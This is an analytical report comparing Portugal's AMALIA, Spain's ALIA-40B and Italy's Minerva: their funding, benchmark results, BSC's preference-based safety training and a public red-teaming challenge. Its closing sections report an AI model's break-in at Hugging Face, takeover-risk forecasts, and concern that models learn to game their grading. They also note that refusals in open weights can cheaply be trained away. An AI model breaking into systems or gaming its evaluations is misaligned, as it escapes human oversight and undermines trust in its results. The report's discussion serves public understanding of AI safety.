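The economist Pedro Lino took the same mistake as a sign that the model has no connection to official sources. In *Amália*, Lino (2026) sees a use for a Portuguese model in cultural heritage, public documents and language research, but not as an everyday tool. Lino thinks the state should organise its public data well and negotiate agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because paying for software that nobody uses does nothing for sovereignty. A commenter in johnbarron's forum thread *Amália and the Future of European Portuguese LLMs* would have spent the whole budget on datasets, so that every future model could learn more about Portugal.

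Dimas had tried to lower expectations before the launch, telling Lusa that AMALIA is not a ChatGPT and only suits a limited set of tasks, such as helping teachers plan lessons or answering citizens' questions without sending their data abroad. Developers are meant to build applications on top of it, which could look up facts in official documents. This answers part of Lino's criticism. But a model that makes up a government when it lacks the answer is a risky starting point for a public service, and developers will have to check such applications carefully.

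Manuel Pita of Lusófona University tested the released model on a more specialised task, labelling texts for social science. In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026), AMALIA classified 748 online comments, translated into European Portuguese, by whether they took a moral stance on authority. Its agreement with human coders was 0.711, where 1 is perfect. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, which are eight and thirteen times larger, reached 0.770 and 0.753.

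Pita then split the definition of authority into narrow yes-or-no questions and combined the answers with a fixed rule. A comment counts if it mentions an authority or the social order and also either judges someone in power or takes a stance on obedience. It also counts if it takes a position on hierarchy or tradition as values. A model that follows the definition should score about the same as before. gpt-oss-120b dropped only to 0.725 and Llama to 0.649, but AMALIA fell to 0.359. Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the definition, and that the rest probably comes from cues such as angry language near the name of a powerful person.

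Another explanation is that AMALIA is bad at the narrow questions. It detected an authority or the social order in fewer than one comment in five, although at least one human coder had labelled half of the comments as about authority. Pita also did not test any other model of AMALIA's size, so the weakness may be common to small models. Either way, researchers who want to use AMALIA to label texts should test it on their own material first.

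The government has broad plans for the second phase. António Leitão Amaro, the minister of the presidency, said in September that AMALIA would help staff at public service counters, according to RTP. The government is considering training it on material from the National Library, the national film archive and museums, and wants to negotiate access to newspaper archives and compensate the publishers. Such text could help more than anything else, because the team has had little good European Portuguese so far.

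Official accounts conflict on whether AMALIA can already handle more than text. According to the digital portal, the July version works with voice, images and video, but in September the government announced voice and images as future additions. The September account is more plausible for the version people can use today, though the team may well have had prototypes in July.

It is not yet clear whether anyone will build on AMALIA. The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* lists planned uses including a teaching assistant, a museum guide and decision support for the navy, but notes that many sovereign AI projects fail at this step. An experimental version is being trained to detect persuasion techniques in news articles, according to Executive Digest's *Governo testa versão da IA Amália para detetar manipulação, apelos ao medo* (2026).

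### Minerva and Italy's other models

Italian researchers began earlier. The history in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) starts in 2020 with GePpeTto, a small model trained on about 14 gigabytes of Italian text. After Meta published its Llama models, several Italian groups adapted those instead. ANITA, from the University of Bari, is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained further on English and Italian examples. *Advanced Natural-based interaction for the ITAlian language* (2024) explains that they updated only a small part of the parameters, which reduces the computing needed.

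Roberto Navigli's group at Sapienza returned to training from scratch with Minerva. It built the models with CINECA, the computing centre that hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, as part of FAIR, a national research programme paid for with recovery funds. The first models, from 2024, had 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Geolocate Linguistic Variations in Social Media Posts* (2024). *The Invalsi Benchmarks* (2024), a study of how well models handle Italian and mathematics, described the largest as still relatively small and limited in performance. The group released a version with 7 billion parameters in November 2024.

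The description "trained mainly on its national language" fits Minerva-7B better than ALIA or AMALIA. According to *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Minerva-7B's training text consisted of 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian, the same amount of English and 200 billion tokens of code. Italian therefore made up 46%, compared with 16% for Spanish in ALIA's mix. ALIA-40B was probably trained on more text in its main language in total, roughly 1.5 trillion tokens of Spanish including repeats, because its training was much longer.

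The share of Italian in the training data fell when the group trained Minerva to answer questions. Most of the datasets it used were in English, and larger models had generated some of them. The group ranked answers with a single scoring model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained mainly on English. Much of the conversational training of all three national models has thus relied on foreign models.

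Minerva's performance in practice is harder to judge. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compares it with GPT-4o, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models in experiments with invented Italian words, and finds that language models show little of the sensitivity to parts of words that guides human readers. These experiments do not show whether Minerva would be useful in an office. Researchers were still studying the 7-billion-parameter version in autumn 2026, which suggests that no larger Minerva has replaced it.

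Public money also supports shared testing. CALAMITA, a collection of Italian tests built by the research community, ran partly on Leonardo, according to *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025). Companies have released their own models, including Almawave's Velvet, Fastweb's MIIA, and EngGPT2-16B-A3B from the IT company Engineering. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares Engineering's model with its competitors.

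None of these is an official model like Spain's or Portugal's, which the government announces, directs and plans to use in its own services. Responsibility within the Italian government is also split. The Ministry of University and Research funds academic work such as Minerva, while the prime minister's office handles AI strategy through its Department for Digital Transformation, which undersecretary Alessio Butti took over in 2022. Neither seems to direct a language model the way SEDIA directs ALIA.

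### What the budgets leave out

The published budgets understate the cost of these models, mainly because they leave out computer time. ALIA's university budget has no line for MareNostrum 5, and BSC provided the computing for AMALIA.

If ALIA-40B's training ran as efficiently as Salamandra-7B's, it took about 2.4 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of 2.50 euros per GPU-hour, that computing would be worth roughly 6 million euros, more than Portugal's entire initial grant. The true figure is probably higher, because large models are harder to train efficiently. On the same assumptions, Minerva-7B's computing would be worth about 260,000 euros and AMALIA's about 65,000.

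AMALIA's estimated cost is so low because others had already paid for EuroLLM-9B. Including that model's training on about 4 trillion tokens would add roughly 540,000 euros. The estimates cover only the final training runs, not failed attempts or experiments. For AMALIA, the larger omitted costs are probably those of earlier research, the web archive and running the model in public services.

The table compares the three models. The Spanish grants also fund work other than ALIA-40B, so the amounts are not directly comparable.

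| | Spain: ALIA-40B | Portugal: AMALIA | Italy: Minerva-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Digital ministry, largely with recovery funds | Government, initially with recovery funds | Research ministry, with recovery funds |
| Public money | 8.4 million euros, plus an unknown part of 40.4 million | 5.5 million euros, plus 1.8 million for the second phase | Unclear |
| Method | From scratch | Continued pre-training of EuroLLM-9B | From scratch |
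| Parameters | 40 billion | 9 billion | 7 billion |
| Openness | Weights and training code | Weights, data and code | Weights |
| Release | January 2025, unfinished; instruction-tuned in December 2025 | July 2026 | November 2024 |

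## Safety work on the models, and what their leaders say about AI risk

BSC has trained ALIA-40B to refuse harmful requests, and the Spanish government has invited the public to look for faults in the model. Both call this work alignment, which in AI research means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Spanish officials mostly use the word to mean reducing bias and harmful answers. Some researchers have a bigger worry, that nobody will be able to control future systems far more capable than ALIA. This worry made headlines in Spain in September 2026, and two of BSC's managers played it down.

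### How BSC aligned ALIA-40B

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) describes the safety training in its model card for the June 2026 version. The training starts with harmful requests written by people. Two Chinese model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, turn these into thousands of variations in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English. Several open models then answer each request, and DeepSeek-V3 rates how harmful the answers are. BSC uses the ratings to pair better answers with worse ones.

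BSC trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair, the training program tries to make this number as small as possible:

−log σ(0.1 × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

In this formula, p is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage began, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. BSC chose the factor 0.1, and a higher value would keep the model closer to its starting point. The model learns what counts as harmful entirely from the pairs, and therefore from DeepSeek's ratings, because the formula doesn't define harm.

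Canton argues that Catalans and other Europeans should have AI that represents their own values. BSC's annotators wrote the first requests, but BSC used a Chinese model to choose the less harmful answers, which fits poorly with that argument. This probably makes little difference for requests about weapons or child abuse, because almost everyone agrees on the right answer. It could matter more for hate speech and defamation, where laws and customs differ between countries. Minerva has a similar problem, since its team ranked answers with a scoring model built on Meta's Llama.

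The June version covers twelve kinds of harm from AILuminate, an industry list of hazards. They include violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and sexual exploitation of children. Indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, account for 2,838 of the 18,033 safety prompts, almost twice as many as if the prompts were split equally among the twelve.

BSC had used far more safety prompts for the January version, the one that developers can rent through Opper, although that version covered only nine kinds of harm:

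| Language | Safety prompts, January 2026 | Safety prompts, June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20,887 | 5,875 | −72% |
| Catalan | 21,074 | 5,397 | −74% |
| Galician | 9,951 | 2,667 | −73% |
| Basque | 13,459 | 2,227 | −83% |
| English | 6,370 | 1,867 | −71% |
| Total | 71,741 | 18,033 | −75% |

BSC cut its other preference data too, and describes the smaller collection as substantially better. It may well be, since a few good examples can teach a model more than many poor ones. But BSC cut the Basque data most, and Basque is the language in which ALIA has most to offer. English makes up only a tenth of the safety prompts, compared with more than half of the prompts for general helpfulness. Anyone trying to misuse the model could easily switch to English, and BSC may be counting on refusals learned in Spanish to carry over.

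BSC's warnings have become milder. In the card for an early instruction-tuned version, which hapticpaper reproduces, BSC warned that the model had not gone through a full alignment procedure to ensure safety. By June it warned only that the model might occasionally give unintended or undesired answers, and it reported better resistance to attacks, but it still called the alignment preliminary. In January BSC had promised that human annotators would refine and curate the process in future versions, but in June it was still using DeepSeek as the judge.

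BSC has published the safety pairs, so outsiders can check DeepSeek's ratings. A Basque or Galician speaker could find mistakes that BSC's staff have missed. Commercial developers rarely release this kind of data.

The safety work on ALIA-40B does not cover every model with ALIA in its name. *ALIA es biomedical 7B Instruct* describes a medical model that the research group SINAI built on Salamandra-7B, so the model did not inherit ALIA-40B's safety training. SINAI warns that it may give harmful or medically inaccurate answers and should not replace professional advice. A clinic that chooses a small specialised model because it is cheaper to run will have to test that model separately.

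### The universities' tests and AESIA's verification

The university agreement published in the BOE required BSC and its four partners to deliver a collection of alignment data in all the languages of Spain by June 2026. The University of Jaén was responsible for compiling it. BSC's published safety pairs may be part of this collection, but that is unconfirmed.

Each of the four universities also had to deliver at least three datasets for evaluating models, covering bias and toxicity as well as performance. But the agreement sets no minimum number for bias or toxicity, so a university could apparently meet the requirement with ordinary language tests alone. Jaén had a further task, due in December 2025, for which the agreement suggests data on detecting offensive language. It is unclear how many of the bias and toxicity tests the partners finished or how ALIA scored on them.

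The government also promised outside supervision. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, published a notice on the January 2025 launch, *ALIA is a pioneering initiative in the European Union*, which describes the ALIA family as verified by the agency and in line with the transparency standards of the EU's AI Act. The notice does not describe what AESIA examined, which tests it ran or what it found.

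AESIA cannot have tested the assistant that people use today before the launch, because ALIA-40B was still an unfinished base model then. Transparency also does not ensure safety, since a developer can document a model's training data thoroughly and still release a model that gives dangerous medical advice. BSC is also exempt from the Act's extra duty to test for systemic risks, because ALIA-40B's training used too little computing to reach the threshold for that duty.

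AESIA is not fully independent of the project either, because it belongs to the ministry that funds ALIA. In March 2026 the ministry still listed ethical standards supervised by AESIA among ALIA's aims. BSC then released the June version without a warranty of regulatory compliance. Such disclaimers are routine for open models, but this one means a town hall should not treat "verified" as a certificate of compliance.

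### Two public challenges

Only the second of the government's two ALIA challenges was about the model's behaviour. In the first, held in December 2025 as part of the National Plan of Green Algorithms, participants proposed ways to make AI use less energy.

The second had an online phase, open to people without technical knowledge, and a final in Barcelona on 3 and 4 March 2026. Participants chose a category, such as defamation, crime, hate, gender bias, or legal, medical and financial advice, and tried to get a bad answer out of ALIA. They approved the answer if it was acceptable and wrote a better one if it wasn't. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation said the aim was a model that recognises a problematic request, sets limits and still offers a useful alternative.

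The online phase drew 974 people from 48 Spanish provinces and 18 countries. They made up to 29,404 attempts, about 30 each, and proposed 1,780 better answers, or about 6 for every 100 attempts. This ratio doesn't measure how often ALIA failed, because some participants may have noticed a bad answer without rewriting it, and others probably asked easy questions.

At the final, 85 people worked in teams on the data from the online phase. They first checked it by hand, then used it to build and test an AI "judge", a model that rates answers by the chosen ethical and safety principles. The judge is potentially the most useful result, because one based on the opinions of people in Spain could replace DeepSeek in BSC's training and make the model's values more clearly Spanish.

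Amazon's cloud company AWS and the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing supported the challenge, and the winning teams shared 9,000 euros.

The ministry published the results without comparing ALIA before and after training on the corrections. A simple test would be to give both versions the same requests and have people rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Few of the corrections may have reached the model, because BSC describes the preference data for the June version as synthetic and lists no dataset from the challenge among those used to teach the model to converse. The volunteers' work may still have influenced how BSC chose or filtered its examples.

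At the prize ceremony, González Veracruz thanked the participants for improving an AI that was "abierta, segura, igualitaria y sin sesgos" (open, safe, egalitarian and unbiased), as quoted in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Más de 1.000 personas colaboran en el desafío* (2026). This is a reasonable aim, but it goes too far as a description because participants had just written 1,780 corrections, some possibly for gender bias.

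### What the leaders have said about risk

When Portugal's AMALIA came out on 1 July 2026, Dimas told Lusa that the Portuguese have their own morality and want to keep control of it. He also said AMALIA should help people share accurate information, for example on the benefits of vaccines, but the model misidentified the prime minister that same month. His comments address alignment, though not catastrophic risk.

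Dimas also called AMALIA "open and responsible" in a second interview with Lusa. He said this meant that anyone working in AI can integrate the model, and that others can extend it and inspect its data. This openness helps outsiders find faults, but it does not replace testing how the model responds to harmful requests.

López addressed AI risk more directly on 5 September, in a lecture at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López* (2026) reports that he called for "global and humanist" governance of AI, with the United Nations as arbiter. The greatest danger he described was the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, which he argued threatens the digital and democratic sovereignty of states. He also mentioned loss of control, asking whether two great powers, "technofascism" or a "wild and autonomous" AI would end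 up at the centre.

López also referred to a recent attack by an AI on Hugging Face, the website where BSC publishes ALIA, which had alarmed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He was glad that Altman had become aware of the danger, but thought Altman should have reacted much earlier to disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes of children. He added that data centres use 30% of Ireland's water, but he seems to have confused water with electricity.

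Three days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI "could kill us all"* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build systems that improve themselves. He wanted coordination between the laboratories or, failing that, costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month.

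Canton expressed the opposite view a week after the resignation. "No nos va a matar a todos" (it won't kill us all), he told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*. He said it was far too early to make such a claim and that the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions. Canton was most likely answering Coxon, because their wording is so similar. He has relevant experience from his years of safety work at Meta.

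On 16 September Diego Perino, who directs BSC's new AI Institute, said that "we are not close to a catastrophe" caused by AI, according to Europa Press' *Diego Perino (Barcelona Supercomputing Center)* (2026). His claim is more limited than Canton's headline, because a person can believe that no catastrophe is close and still think one likely within twenty years. Canton's word "premature" also leaves some room for a later change of mind, unlike his headline.

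Some Spanish academics are more dismissive of talk about extinction. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, three AI experts call it a smokescreen for immediate problems. They want the authorities to treat recent hacks by language models as cybercrimes and hold the developers directly liable.

These remarks cannot be taken to represent everyone in charge, because Valero, Magalhães, Navigli and the Portuguese and Italian ministers may hold quite different views.

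### Are the national models dangerous?

ALIA, AMALIA and Minerva are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. BSC considers the June version of ALIA unreliable at reasoning and unable to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. Dimas told Lusa that nobody expects AMALIA to win a mathematics olympiad or discover the next paradigm in AI. The consortium plans a version with 22 billion parameters, which would still be small compared with the most advanced systems.

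The debate about extinction concerns AI agents, which act with more autonomy and less human supervision than an ordinary chatbot. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, draws this distinction in Mayo (2026), *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*. The distinction is useful but not sharp, because agents usually run on language models. BSC's newest version of ALIA can already request outside tools, which is one of the abilities an agent needs. ALIA is safe in this respect for now mainly because it is not very capable.

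Misuse, the risk Canton stresses, is more realistic. BSC and the AMALIA team have published their models' weights, so they cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or stop anyone from training the refusals away. BSC needed only 48 GPUs for the whole alignment stage, and undoing it would probably take fewer. The safety training therefore protects ordinary users much better than it stops determined criminals.

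Such a criminal would have little reason to choose ALIA, since stronger open models are just as easy to download. A national model might still be useful to someone who wanted to flood a Basque or Portuguese election with convincing fake comments, though Gemma would do nearly as well in Portuguese. Ordinary harms are more likely, such as a wrong answer about a tax deadline or a biased reply to a job seeker. The safety data and public challenges address these harms, but better measurements are needed to show whether they work.

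### Are the most advanced systems dangerous?

The weakness of the national models is not evidence that stronger systems built elsewhere are safe. The disagreement about those stronger systems is partly about timing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. But MercoPress also reports that he considers the risk from present models low, so he and Perino may hold similar views on those models. Hubinger is concerned about superintelligence that arises when AI systems design and train their own successors. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

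Coxon expects trouble much sooner and told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). If either is right, Perino's reassurance is wrong.

The smokescreen argument has some merit, because Anthropic was preparing to go public when Coxon resigned, and talk of immense power can attract investors. But Coxon left the company, and admitting to having no plan for its most dangerous product is an odd way for a company to attract investors. The warning could also be correct even if it is self-interested. The legal liability that the Spanish academics want would also give companies a reason to prevent larger disasters, so the two camps could support some of the same laws.

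Canton emphasizes bad intentions and leaves out the possibility that a model does damage nobody asked for. Coxon cited an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July as a warning sign. If nobody told the model to do this, it was not misuse, and catching malicious users would not have prevented it.

Christiano is concerned because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and because models are learning to game the grading. The AMALIA team had a small, harmless version of the first problem when training with a scoring program made their model worse at following instructions. They noticed because they had separate tests with answers they could check. Such a fault would be much harder to find in a system more capable than its examiners.
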